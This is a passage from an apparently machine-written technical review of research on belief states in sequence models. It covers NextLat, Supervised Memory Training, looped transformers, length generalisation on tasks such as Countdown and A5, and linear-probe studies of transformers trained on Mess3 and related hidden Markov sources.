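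Hu and colleagues had also tried using nodes partway along the arm as goals, but it didn't work. When Frydenlund returned to a fixed dataset, 100 labels and the original prompt order, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. Frydenlund concludes that the star graph is unsuitable for judging new planning methods. That seems right for claims about planning in general. The task is still useful for comparing objectives on identical data, but a single success or failure is weak evidence by itself.

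### Countdown

In Countdown, a model has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. To reach 35 from 3, 7, 25 and 40, for example, it could write 7 − 3 = 4, 40 ÷ 4 = 10, and 25 + 10 = 35. The first equation is useful only if the later ones can reach the target, so the model has to plan ahead.

Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on 500,000 problems, passing over them about 200 times, and held back a tenth of the target numbers for testing. They also inserted eight filler tokens before each solution to give the model extra computation. Next-token training reached 33.1% accuracy and the Belief State Transformer 42.3%. The other objectives depended on the horizon:

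| Horizon | Multi-token prediction | Joint multi-token prediction | NextLat | NextLat's lead over multi-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2% | 39.0% | 54.8% | 15.6 points |
| 4 | 49.7% | 49.4% | 57.6% | 7.9 points |
| 8 | 57.3% | 55.0% | 58.7% | 1.4 points |

Most errors at horizon 1 were in the last equation. When a model reached numbers that couldn't make the target, it would write a false equation that ended in the target anyway, such as 25 + 11 = 35. NextLat's last equation was correct 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the next best method.

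NextLat has a large advantage over ordinary multi-token prediction when each method looks one extra token ahead, but the advantage nearly disappears at horizon 8. Multi-token prediction has no belief-state guarantee at any horizon, so most of NextLat's gain on this task doesn't require one. A plausible explanation is that both methods give earlier positions more information about later tokens, but NextLat needs a shorter horizon because it passes that information back through the chain of hidden states.

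At horizon 1, most of the gain came from predicting the hidden state itself rather than from less noisy token targets. Accuracy was 38.2% with only the KL loss, which compares only token probabilities, 50.7% with only the regression loss on the hidden state, and 54.8% with both.

However, Teoh and colleagues apply the token-level losses only to the solution, but apply the regression loss to the problem statement as well. The regression loss therefore trains the model at positions where the other objectives give it no direct signal. Restricting the regression loss to the solution would show how much this matters, but they don't report such a test. The same difference affects the star graph comparison, where the edge list is much longer than the path.

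There is some evidence that compression itself helps. Teoh and colleagues observed that a narrower dynamics model worked better on both Countdown and the star graph, as one would expect if a tighter bottleneck favours simpler states. But they didn't study the effect of width systematically. They also used only one training set size for each task, so although NextLat can be more accurate with the same examples, their results don't show how many fewer it would need to match another method.

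### Predicting later words in short stories

Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on 2.7 million stories from TinyStories, a dataset of simple synthetic children's stories, using a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. They then froze the models and trained 20 linear probes on each model's hidden states to predict future tokens, one for each distance from 1 to 20 tokens ahead. The closer the hidden states are to belief states, the better the probes should predict distant tokens.

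Probes on NextLat's states were the best at predicting distant tokens, even with a horizon of 1, and matched those on an ordinarily trained model at predicting the next token. Probes on the Belief State Transformer and both kinds of multi-token model were worse than the ordinary model's at predicting the next token. For the multi-token models, performance also fell sharply as the distance to the predicted token grew.

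A linear probe measures how easily a simple readout can extract information, not whether the information is present. This puts ordinary multi-token prediction at a disadvantage, because the probes read its shared layers before the additional transformer layer that normally produces each prediction. A state that helps predict a word 20 positions later is more informative, but not necessarily more compact. The stories were also fairly plentiful, so this experiment tests how each objective affects the information in the hidden states rather than how well the objectives work with scarce data.

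The TinyStories experiments also hint that richer targets matter most at short horizons. Replacing the KL loss with prediction of the actual token made the probes clearly worse at horizon 1 but made little difference at horizon 8.

### Cost and stability

The objectives differ greatly in cost. Teoh and colleagues measured training speed on models with about 1.3 billion parameters:

| Objective | Training steps per second, horizon 1 | Training steps per second, horizon 8 |
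|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction (no horizon) | 3.09 | – |
| NextLat | 3.09 | 1.73 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2.80 | 1.70 |
| Joint multi-token prediction | 3.15 | 2.02 |
| Belief State Transformer (no horizon) | 0.89 | – |

At horizon 1, NextLat trains as fast as an ordinary transformer. On Countdown, this version came within 2.5 points of multi-token prediction at horizon 8, which trains at little more than half the speed. The Belief State Transformer is much slower, even when it trains on only 10% of its prefix–suffix pairs. Hu and colleagues developed a faster version that uses a shared encoder and 2% of the pairs. On TinyStories, it predicted the next token as well as an ordinary transformer. It ran about four times as fast as the original but was still about four times slower than the ordinary transformer.

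When Teoh and colleagues trained NextLat on web text, the regression loss rose near the end of training, as the learning rate fell. The increase was much larger with AdamW, a standard optimiser, than with the newer Muon. Changing the form of the loss, its weight and other training settings didn't prevent the rise. But the dynamics model's predictions of upcoming tokens kept improving, so the rise may reflect a change in the scale of the hidden states rather than worse predictions. Teoh and colleagues say they don't know the cause. They also say it's unclear whether larger models need the KL loss or horizons beyond one step.

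## Is it the compressed state or the repeated update that generalises?

Recurrent networks have both a compact state and a repeated update, so their success on parity doesn't show which one matters. Finding the right summary may leave a network with little else to learn, or the network may also have to compute each state from the previous one to generalise. Separating these explanations requires testing networks with only one of these properties, or comparing networks that share the same states but compute them differently.

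### A transformer and the small network trained beside it

NextLat's small dynamics model, which predicts the transformer's next hidden state, can also run on its own as a recurrent network after training. Teoh and colleagues tested both the transformer and the dynamics model on the A5 word problem, where each had to output the running result after every permutation.

Training used one million distinct sequences of 12 permutations, and testing used about 100,000 sequences of 36. The transformer had two layers and 6.43 million parameters, and the dynamics model had 2.62 million. The dynamics model was trained only on single steps. In the test, the transformer supplied the hidden state for the first permutation and the dynamics model computed everything after that.

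The NextLat transformer tracked the permutations better than an ordinary transformer for the first 12 steps, but it failed on longer sequences. The dynamics model was still more than 95% accurate on sequences of 36 steps.

Both networks learned from the same hidden states, so the quality of those states can't explain the difference. The transformer computes each state from the whole sequence, and its way of combining 12 permutations doesn't extend to 36. The dynamics model only has to learn how to combine one running result with one permutation. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 such pairs, and the training set contains about 11 million steps, or roughly 3,000 per pair. The same data covers almost none of the 2 × 10^21 possible sequences of 12.

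The result at 36 steps suggests that the dynamics model learned a single rule, although a separate rule for each of the 12 positions would also have fitted the training data.

However, the transformer was probably too shallow for this task. An ordinary two-layer transformer failed even when trained on sequences of length 36, and the doubling construction would need six layers at that length. A deeper NextLat transformer might have done better. Teoh and colleagues also didn't train the small network alone in the usual way, so it is unclear how much the transformer's states helped it.

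### A teacher and a student with the same memory

*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison. It introduces Supervised Memory Training (SMT), which uses a transformer to teach a recurrent network with the same memory limit.

The teacher has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the sequence so far and produces a fixed-size memory, by default 16 vectors of 256 numbers. The decoder predicts the next tokens, usually 64, each from this memory and the true tokens in between. It has no access to the earlier sequence, so the memory has to hold whatever the past contributes to those predictions. The memory is therefore an approximate predictive state with a limited horizon.

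The student learns to compute the teacher's next memory from the current memory and the next token. Training also adjusts the encoder to reduce the student's prediction error, and this favours memories that a network can update one step at a time. Another loss term keeps the memories spread out so that they don't collapse to a single vector.

The length test used a stack of numbers. A push puts a number on top of the stack, and a pop removes the top number, which the model must output. The teacher did better than the student on sequences as long as those in training, but the student did much better on longer ones.

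The teacher's memory was as small as the student's, and the student learned its memories from the teacher, so a small predictive state was not enough to handle longer sequences. The main difference is that the teacher computes every memory afresh from the whole sequence, including positions that never occurred in training, while the student updates its previous memory. But this is only one synthetic task, and the student also had some extra training on its own memories.

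SMT also shows how information can travel back through a chain of one-step predictions. In a retrieval task, the model had to remember one marked token until the end of the sequence. SMT learned the task with a decoder that predicted one step ahead, but only if the student's error could adjust the encoder. Each step's memory then shaped the one before it, from the end of the sequence back to the marked token. NextLat relies on the same process. On stories and images, however, a longer decoder horizon helped much more than letting the student's error adjust the encoder.

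### What SMT says about data efficiency

The usual way to train a recurrent network is to run it through a sequence and pass the error signal back through every step. Over hundreds of steps, this signal often fades or grows out of control. SMT avoids the problem because the teacher's attention connects distant tokens directly.

SMT needed about as much data as ordinary recurrent training to reach a given loss on TinyStories, but less on MNIST, where the networks read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. To continue a pen stroke, a network has to remember pixels from the rows above, which may be hundreds of steps back. Predicting the next character of a simple story depends more on recent text.

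The networks in this comparison all had a fixed-size state and a reused update, so the gain on images came from a better way of training them, and these results don't show that compression saves data. The study also measured data as the total number of tokens processed, including repeats, so a network that needed less data may not have needed fewer distinct examples.

### Drift and unfamiliar states

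Repeating an update also makes small errors build up. After SMT, the student predicts the next memory well from the teacher's current memory, but in use it has to start from its own previous prediction. On TinyStories, the accumulated errors left the student with a test loss of 2.5.

To correct the drift, the student was run on its own memories and trained to match the teacher's memory at each step. After 150,000 steps of SMT, 300 steps of this correction were enough to lower the loss to 0.5. Applying the correction to an untrained student lowered the loss only to 2.0, so both stages were necessary.

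The corrected student drifted more than before at the start of a sequence, but its drift levelled off at a much lower value. Single-step error only partly predicted that value. A network can therefore learn an accurate update for the states in its training data and still fail over many steps, because the update doesn't correct earlier mistakes.

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) proposes a related explanation, the "unexplored states hypothesis", in which recurrent models fail on long sequences when training has covered only some of the states they can reach. Mamba-2 models kept predicting well on texts of 32,000 tokens after 100 further training steps in which some sequences started from states that the model reaches in practice. The 130-million-parameter version had originally trained on texts of 2,048 tokens.

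A network can avoid this problem entirely if its states merge. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks to read a string of bits and output the parity so far after each one. With enough training, the networks abruptly began to generalise perfectly to strings of any length. In their analysis, the internal states for different strings merge until the network works as a finite-state machine.

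Merging explains why compression and a repeated update can work better together than either alone. If all even strings lead to one vector and all odd strings to another, only four combinations of state and input exist. A network that handles all four correctly can also handle longer strings, because they only repeat those combinations. Without merging, a recurrent network might reach a slightly different vector after every string, so it would keep having to update from unfamiliar states.

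### Repeated updates without a small state

Looped transformers have the repeated update without the compressed state, the opposite of SMT's teacher. They pass their hidden vectors through the same block of layers several times, so they can do more computation on longer inputs without extra parameters. But they keep a vector for every position, so their memory grows with the input.

Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, tested looped transformers on a task in which five people hold balls of different colours and swap them in pairs. The model has to say who holds which ball at the end. Training covered 2 to 10 swaps, with no labels for the steps in between, and the model ran one loop per swap. The table shows how often all five answers were correct:

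| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Looped, one layer | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Ordinary, seven layers | 28.1% | 0% |
| Looped, four wider layers | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary, twelve wider layers | 38.1% | 0% |

On the training lengths, the one-layer looped network used about as much computation as the seven-layer ordinary network, and both were perfect. Reusing layers therefore helped on longer sequences even without a small state. But all the networks were close to chance on 40 to 80 swaps.

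The benefit also depended on the input format. The looped model reached 90.6% when each swap was a single token and the model had no explicit position information. Adding standard position information reduced this to 18.0%. With position information and swaps described in short sentences, the model was perfect on the training lengths but scored 0.3% on 11 to 19 swaps. A network can't easily reuse its update if each operation appears in a different place or in a form tied to the trained positions.

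Running more loops than swaps helped up to a point. In one model, 25% more loops raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but three times as many loops gave only 24.4%. Training used up to 12.8 million generated examples, so the study tests length generalisation rather than learning from limited data.

Together with the earlier experiments, these results cover all four combinations of the two properties:

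| Network | Fixed-size state | Reused update | Result beyond the training length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | No | No | Poor on ball swaps |
| SMT's teacher | Yes | No | Much worse than its student on the stack task |
| Looped transformer | No | Yes | Good up to about twice the training length on ball swaps |
| NextLat's dynamics model | Yes | Yes | Good at three times the training length on A5 |

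The tasks and training methods differ too much to rank the rows precisely, but in every comparison within a single study, the network that reuses an update does better. None of these comparisons shows a small state extending to longer sequences without a reused update.

### What a looped transformer carries from loop to loop

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examined how looped transformers extrapolate. In one task, the model starts at an entity in an artificial knowledge graph and follows a list of relations, each leading to another entity. Training used lists of up to 11 relations and labelled only the final entity.

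One type of looped transformer learned to keep the current entity at the position where it would later give the answer. On each loop, it attended to the next relation, applied it to the entity, and replaced the entity with the result. When Liang and colleagues inserted the state from a different example, the model applied the next relation from the original example to the inserted entity. Although the model could use a vector at every position, it learned to work much like a recurrent network whose state holds a single entity.

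Another type stored each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that produced it. After a few more loops, these states became much less useful for the next step, even though the model's output layer could still read one entity correctly in 96.9% of cases. The score for the next step fell from 0.650 with the fresh state to 0.038 with the old one. Adding a particular vector to the old state raised the score to 0.698.

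This shows that a network can have a belief state without having a working algorithm. By definition, a belief state contains all the information needed for the next step, but that information can be in a form that the network's update can't use.

Both types broke down on much longer inputs. For the model that stored its entity at the answer position, Liang and colleagues traced much of the failure to a deteriorated state, and found that the model could still apply the rule. On inputs of 30 tokens, it got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. This rose to 83.6% when they replaced its state with the one it had at the same loop on a 20-token version of the input.

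Neither type recovered reliably from errors. If a model makes an error with probability h at each step and never recovers, the chance that K steps are all correct is (1 − h)^K. An error rate of 1% gives an 89% chance of completing 12 steps without an error, but a 37% chance of completing 100. In practice the error rate also rose with length, so accuracy fell faster than this.

### Right answers without the intermediate states

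Some looped transformers gave correct answers on longer inputs even though Liang and colleagues couldn't recover the true intermediate states. This happened in a task where the model starts with a number s and repeatedly replaces it with

s × x + 1, modulo M,

where each x is the next number in the input.

When M is 50, the model may not need the early states. If two of the later inputs are 5 and 10, the starting number is multiplied by 50, which is zero modulo 50, so the starting number has no effect on the answer. A model that reads the whole input can then get the right answer by computing only the last part of the calculation. For M = 50, the correct intermediate values became clear only near the final steps.

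When M is prime, multiplying by any number that isn't a multiple of M keeps different states different, so this shortcut isn't available. The type of model that stored its state at the answer position handled longer inputs for all five composite values of M tested (25, 30, 35, 40 and 50). Among the primes, it succeeded for 11 but not for 19 or 29.

A network that reads the inputs one at a time can't use the shortcut in the same way. It can't yet determine whether a 5 and a 10 will come later, so its belief state has to include the current number. The looped transformer has all the inputs from the start, so its success on longer inputs doesn't prove that it tracks the intended state. A state may also be present even when it can't be read with the model's output layer.

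### Passing hidden states from token to token

Some transformers, such as the Recurrent Looped Transformer of Zhang and colleagues, apply a repeated update along the sequence by passing a hidden state from each token to the next, while still attending to earlier tokens. When Zhang and colleagues removed the passed state, the model's accuracy on parity and on swaps of five objects dropped to chance.

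When the network passed its state only once every four tokens, accuracy on 64-bit parity stayed at 99%, but accuracy on 64 swaps fell from 100% to 20%. This fits the tasks, since parity needs only a count of the ones, while the result of the swaps depends on their order. How often a network has to update its state therefore depends on how easily it can combine several inputs at once.

*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to language models with one billion parameters. The model combines the final hidden state from the previous token with the next token and feeds the result into its first layer, whereas an ordinary transformer feeds back only the token. The model can still read earlier states through attention, so it doesn't have to compress its past.

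To avoid training token by token, the method runs the whole text through the model several times. Each pass uses the hidden states from the previous pass, shifted by one position. When training used at most two passes, the feedback became unstable if it ran for longer than in training. Using three passes for 3% of the training batches kept the loss flat through 30 rounds of feedback.

The resulting models matched or came close to ordinary transformers trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. The same trained model did better on maths and coding problems with feedback than without it. Passing a state forward can therefore make language models more data-efficient without a memory bottleneck. But the extra passes use more computation per token, and better scores on these problems don't show that the model learned more general algorithms.

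### Training each loop to make one step of progress

A looped architecture does not specify what each loop should compute. *PAR* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) specifies this during training with progress-aligned recurrence, which trains the output after loop k to give the correct state after the first k operations. The method also rescales the hidden vectors after each loop to keep their size constant.

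They converted Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model, into a looped model by reusing its middle eight layers. After training on at most 32 swaps of five objects, the looped model tracked all five objects correctly in 95.5% of sequences of 512 swaps, averaged over six runs. The Recurrent Looped Transformer had reached 55.7% at that length.

The same pretrained model did much worse when trained to write out the full state after every swap. It was perfect at 32 swaps, but accuracy fell to 35.6% at 64 and to chance at 256. Each written state contains everything needed to continue, so the model probably struggles either to find the next swap in a longer text or to apply it reliably.

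In a separate test, Wang, Hu and colleagues varied the training targets and the rescaling while keeping the architecture and the training data the same. The models trained on up to 16 operations and had to locate one of the five objects, so guessing gives 20%. The last column lists the separate runs:

| What the loops learn to predict | Constant vector size | Accuracy at 256 operations |
|---|---|---|
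| The final answer, at every loop | Yes | 21%, 21% |
| The final answer, at the last loop only | No | 15% |
| The final answer, at the last loop only | Yes | 26%, 19%, 36% |
| The state after each operation | No | 20% |
| The state after each operation | Yes | 100%, 100%, 99% |

All of these models reuse the same layers on every loop, but only the version with both changes generalised to sequences 16 times as long. The targets push the model towards a step-by-step rule, and the rescaling removes one source of drift.

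Real data rarely has labels for every intermediate state, but Wang, Hu and colleagues found a partial substitute that needs only final answers. The first ten operations of a longer problem form a complete problem, so the model's own answer to the shorter problem can be the target for loop 10 on the longer one. The best version reached 85% at 256 operations, though two of the five versions extrapolated poorly.

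Larger models were less reliable. Among Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the best run at each size reached 100% at 256 operations, but the averages across runs ranged from 58% to 81%. The method also helped little in finding whether one point in a graph can be reached from another. That search can spread along many paths at once, so the loops have no single sequence of states to follow.

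How well models generalised to longer sequences also depended on the network they were trained from. On the A5 word problem, models that started from the original pretrained network handled sequences 16 times as long as those in training. Wang, Hu and colleagues also trained a model from a network that could already solve the training lengths in a single pass. This model had the same architecture and step-by-step targets, but it failed at about 1.4 times the training length. It kept its single-pass solution and never learned the repeated update.

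## Belief states found inside trained networks

NextLat and SMT train networks to form belief states. Ordinary next-token training may also produce them, and researchers can test this when they know exactly how the data was generated. They train a network on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a source like the two-state example, whose hidden state changes at random. Bayes' rule gives the correct belief about the hidden state after any sequence, so they can check whether the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the sequence, contain that belief.

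Researchers usually look for belief states with a linear probe. Suppose a sequence produces the activation vector a in the network, and the correct belief after that sequence is b. Given many such pairs, least squares finds the matrix W and the vector c that minimize the average squared distance between Wa + c and b. If Wa + c is also close to b on sequences left out of the fit, the belief can be recovered from the activations by taking weighted sums and adding a constant.

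### The Mess3 experiment

Adam Shai, Sarah Marzen and colleagues introduced this test for transformers in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*. Their main source, Mess3, has three states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, each with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol matching its new state with probability 0.85, or one of the other two symbols, each with probability 0.075.

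An observer who starts by assigning probability one third to each state updates to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) after seeing an A. If a B follows, the belief becomes (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The second state is now the most likely, but because of the earlier A, the first is still much more likely than the third.

The three probabilities sum to 1, so every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each new symbol maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy that reaches into one corner. Repeating this gives copies within copies, so the beliefs form a fractal, a pattern so intricate that it is unlikely to turn up by accident.

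The team trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences of up to ten symbols. At each position, a transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. In this network, the vector had 64 numbers. A linear map from the final residual stream to the triangle closely reproduced the fractal, although the network was trained only on symbols, not on states or beliefs.

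Several controls support the result. The fit was poor early in training and improved gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the pattern. A probe fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When the team shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the probe placed every sequence at the centre of the triangle, so the probe can't produce the fractal from activations unrelated to the beliefs.

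However, Mess3 is an easy case for belief states, because its next-symbol probabilities already determine the belief. The probability that the next symbol is an A is

0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in A),

and the same holds for B and C. In the terms used earlier, the source is 1-observable, so any network that predicts the next symbol perfectly must have the belief's information in its final layer. The experiment adds that the information is there in linear form. This isn't automatic, since the output layer turns its linear scores into probabilities by a nonlinear step.

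### Beliefs spread across several layers

A second source, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), is a harder test. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their XOR. The observer doesn't know where in the cycle a sequence starts and has to work it out from the bits. There are 36 possible beliefs, and many give the same probabilities for the next bit.

A linear probe recovered these beliefs when the team joined the activations of all the transformer's layers into one vector, but not from any single layer, including the last. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true ones with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. They matched differences in next-bit predictions with an R² of only 0.31, so the network had stored information that it didn't need to predict the next bit.

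This fits the theorem by Hu and colleagues that next-token prediction need not produce a belief state. The theorem concerns only the vector entering the output head, which later positions never read, so that vector can omit information useful only for later predictions. The theorem doesn't establish how often training finds a solution without a belief state.

The Mess3 paper goes further and suggests that the best possible prediction requires the layers at each position to together contain the whole belief state. That can't be true for every source. In the end-mark parity example, a transformer can wait until the mark to compute the parity, so no layer needs to hold it before then. The belief state doesn't have to be represented linearly either, since a hand-built transformer predicts RRXOR perfectly without doing so. The experiments therefore show that training produces linear belief states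 for some small sources, even though perfect prediction doesn't always require them.

### How attention approximates a step-by-step update

Bayes' rule updates the belief one symbol at a time, but attention processes all positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 handles this mismatch.

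In the first layer, attention mixes vectors that each depend only on the symbol at their own position. A natural approximation is therefore to start from the average belief and add a separate correction for each symbol, as if it were the only one observed:

belief ≈ average belief + sum of (belief given one symbol alone − average belief).

Older symbols matter less because the source may have changed state since emitting them. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, the correction from a symbol n steps back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)^n.

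One of their networks trained on a noisier version of Mess3, with x = 0.15 and symbols that match the state with probability 0.6. A fresh A changes the belief by (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). One step later this has shrunk by a factor of 0.55, to (0.147, −0.073, −0.073). If the next symbol is a B, it adds (−0.133, 0.267, −0.133). Adding both to one third each gives about (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), close to the exact belief:

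| Symbols so far | Exact belief in A, B, C | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.347, 0.527, 0.127 |
| A, A | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 |
| A, repeated many times | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.926, 0.037, 0.037 |

The sum overcounts repeated evidence, because each A after the first adds less information than it would on its own. The rest of the layer, which works on each position separately, then has to correct the approximate beliefs to match the exact ones.

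The trained networks followed this scheme closely. Their attention weights shrank with distance at the predicted rate and hardly depended on the symbols. The activations after attention formed the fractal that the approximate formula predicts, and the final activations formed the exact fractal. The formula fitted best when symbols matched the state with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6.

Piotrowski and colleagues also predicted that a single attention head would fail when x is above 1/3. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so the correction changes sign with every step. At x = 0.5, for example, the source never stays in the same state, so an A now makes state A less likely at the next step. A single head can't produce the alternating signs because attention weights can't be negative. As predicted, networks with one head learned an incomplete version of the beliefs, while networks with two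 heads learned the full pattern, with the heads pushing in opposite directions.

At every position, these transformers compute the right belief afresh from all the symbols, like SMT's teacher, instead of updating the previous belief. They also learned a separate vector for each position in short sequences, so the results don't show what would happen on longer ones. The scheme can't explain RRXOR, where no earlier bit by itself carries information about the next one.

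### Exact inference beyond the training length

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested longer sequences. Each training sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols, and began with a header that specified the model's probabilities. A network therefore had to learn a method that works for any of these hidden Markov models, rather than memorise one.

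They compared the entropy of the network's predictions, a measure of uncertainty in bits, with the entropy that exact Bayesian inference gives. The training sequences had 20 steps. They also trained a variant without attention in its top two layers. The table shows the average error in bits:

| Length | Full transformer | Without attention in the top two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps (training length) | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
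| 30 steps | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 steps | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

The full transformer's error grew about 170-fold at 1.5 times the training length and 380-fold at 2.5 times, but remained small compared with the maximum entropy of five options, 2.3 bits. The error rose smoothly, without a jump at step 20. Agarwal and colleagues take this as strong evidence of a recursive algorithm that works at any position.

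The smooth rise is weaker evidence than that. In most randomly drawn sources of this kind, old observations soon stop mattering, so a network that uses only recent ones could stay accurate for a long time without recursion. The paper also describes the training target inconsistently, in one place as the next observation and in another as the hidden state. Training on the hidden state would help considerably, much like the aligned labels for modular addition.

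The variant's predictions were still within 0.002 bits of the exact entropy at the training length, but they were useless at 50 steps. Near-perfect inference at one length is therefore little evidence that the method extends to other lengths.

In a comparison of architectures on the same task, Mamba had an error of 0.024 bits, a transformer 0.049 and an LSTM 0.411. The LSTM did no better than a network with neither attention nor recurrence, so a fixed-size state and a repeated update were again not enough. In this task, the state has to hold both the source's probabilities from the header and the current belief, and the update has to combine them. The ranking of Mamba above the transformer is less certain, because the transformer in the first table was about the same size and had an error some 650 times smaller.

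In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on a single three-state source and found that it did rely on recent symbols. Its attention concentrated on a few of them, and its output weights almost exactly matched the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. Such a predictor never updates a belief, but its output can be close to the exact prediction when older symbols carry little information.

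### Longer training and larger networks

Transformers trained on Mess3 represent beliefs more accurately the longer they train. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 of them for ten times as long as in the original experiment. The probe's error fell roughly as a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in training reduced it by about the same factor. The prediction loss fell in a similar way, but this doesn't show that the more accurate beliefs caused the better predictions.

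In another network, trained ten times longer still, the probe error stopped falling after about 30 million steps, then rose and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was converging on a slightly different representation that it could compute exactly, and passed close to the Bayesian beliefs on the way. A simple model of this idea reproduces the shape of the error curve but not its values.

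This study kept network size fixed. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on size in *Transformers learn factored representations*, where they also test how compact the beliefs are. They ran five independent three-state processes at once and merged their five symbols into a single token, so nothing in the data showed that there were five parts. A joint belief over all 3^5 = 243 combinations of states takes 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs take two numbers each, or 10 in total, and lose no information when the processes are independent.

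The transformer learned the compact version. At the start of training, it took about 100 dimensions to explain 95% of the variation in its activations. By the end it took 11, whereas a joint belief would have required 135. Networks four times as wide had ample room for the joint belief but gave similar results.

The team then replaced some tokens with random ones. This links the beliefs about the five processes, because an observer can't tell whether a given token is informative about all of them or none. Keeping five separate beliefs now makes predictions worse. The networks still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% random tokens they stayed near 10, and with a higher share they slowly came to use more dimensions.

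This is good evidence that ordinary training favours compact beliefs, at least at first, even when a larger state would predict better. Teoh and colleagues' argument that nothing pushes a transformer to compress is therefore too strong for sources like these. Recurrence had no clear advantage. Plain recurrent networks and LSTMs also learned the separate beliefs, but as they got wider, their activations spread over more dimensions than the transformer's.

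### What a linear probe cannot show

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the belief, but the network may not use it. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* acknowledges that its experiments didn't test whether the network uses the belief. Testing this requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and check whether the predictions change as the new belief implies.

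Dai and colleagues gave pretrained language models sequences from hidden Markov models. While a model read one sequence, they replaced some of its activations with those from another sequence that led to a different belief. In the later layers of Qwen-3-1.7B, this changed the predictions as expected, even when they altered only the directions that the probe reads. For a source that requires long memory, the belief was already easy to read in the first three layers, but replacing the entire vector there did not have this effect. Later layers can get the information they need from other positions, so they don't have to use the belief at this one.

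Another model, OLMo-2-1B, predicted the sequences poorly even though a probe could read the correct beliefs from its activations. Replacing whole vectors didn't make its predictions follow the beliefs either.

Across the sources, the most effective intervention in Qwen changed a prediction computed from the last few symbols. Dai and colleagues conclude that the language models approximate the right answer from a window of recent symbols instead of updating a belief step by step, even when a longer memory would improve their predictions.

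Mess3 is well suited to interventions because the formula above gives the correct prediction for every belief. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses interventions to test the original network and finds that probes fitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) tend to pick out directions that fail the test, so a probe can fit well and still identify the wrong directions.

The researcher also has to choose which moment the belief refers to. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) distinguishes the belief about the state just after a symbol from the belief about the state that will emit the next symbol. A linear probe fits both equally well on Mess3, because each is a linear function of the other plus a constant. But if an intervention represents certainty about state A, the next symbol should be A with probability 0.77 under the first reading and 0.85 under the second, so confusing the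 two would make a correct direction look wrong.

A probe's score is hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) generated ordinary text with a language model while adding one of eight vectors to the model's activations, which slightly changed its choice of words. The eight vectors formed a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active vector changed to one of its neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer from scratch on this text. A probe identified the active vector 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the writing model and the ring.

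The probe's R² for the full belief was 0.49. For a second network, trained on text where the active vector could jump to any of the other seven, it was 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore reflects recognising the vector from recent words, which doesn't require information about how the states follow one another. Still, of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states in a ring, the true order best fitted the first network's average activations for the eight states, while it did not stand out in the second network.

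Probes also don't show whether a network has discarded the rest of the history. On Mess3, the probe uses only two directions out of 64, so it doesn't measure what the others contain. The 11 dimensions in the five-process experiment are better evidence of compression, but they cover only 95% of the variation, and the remainder could still contain details of the past. Mess3 is also poorly suited to testing whether a network forgets, because different histories generally lead to different beliefs. Even a minimal belief state, stored precisely enough, would preserve nearly all of the past. RRXOR is more suitable because it has only 36 beliefs, so a network could use the same representation for all histories that lead to the same belief.

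These experiments provide very little evidence about learning from scarce data. There are only 59,049 possible Mess3 sequences of ten symbols, and the original network trained on 64 million samples, an average of more than 1,000 per possible sequence. The network had therefore already seen the sequences that were held out from the probe in cross-validation. Farrugia-Roberts also drew new samples for every training step, as did Agarwal and colleagues. Jerpelea came closest to a data-constrained setting, training a network for five passes over about 102 million tokens, but did not compare the results with those from smaller or larger datasets.

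A network trained on a few hundred Mess3 sequences might learn the source's belief states, or only a lookup table like the one described earlier. Testing a probe on sequences the network has never seen could help distinguish the two. Repeating the test with training sets of different sizes would show how much data a network needs before the belief states appear.

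## Tests of whether a model has learned the world behind its data

The probing experiments looked inside networks for beliefs about a known source. Other researchers test whether a model trained on sequences from a known world, such as a street map or a board game, behaves as if it had learned that world's states and rules. They call an internal model of the states and the transitions between them a world model.

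### What it means to recover a world

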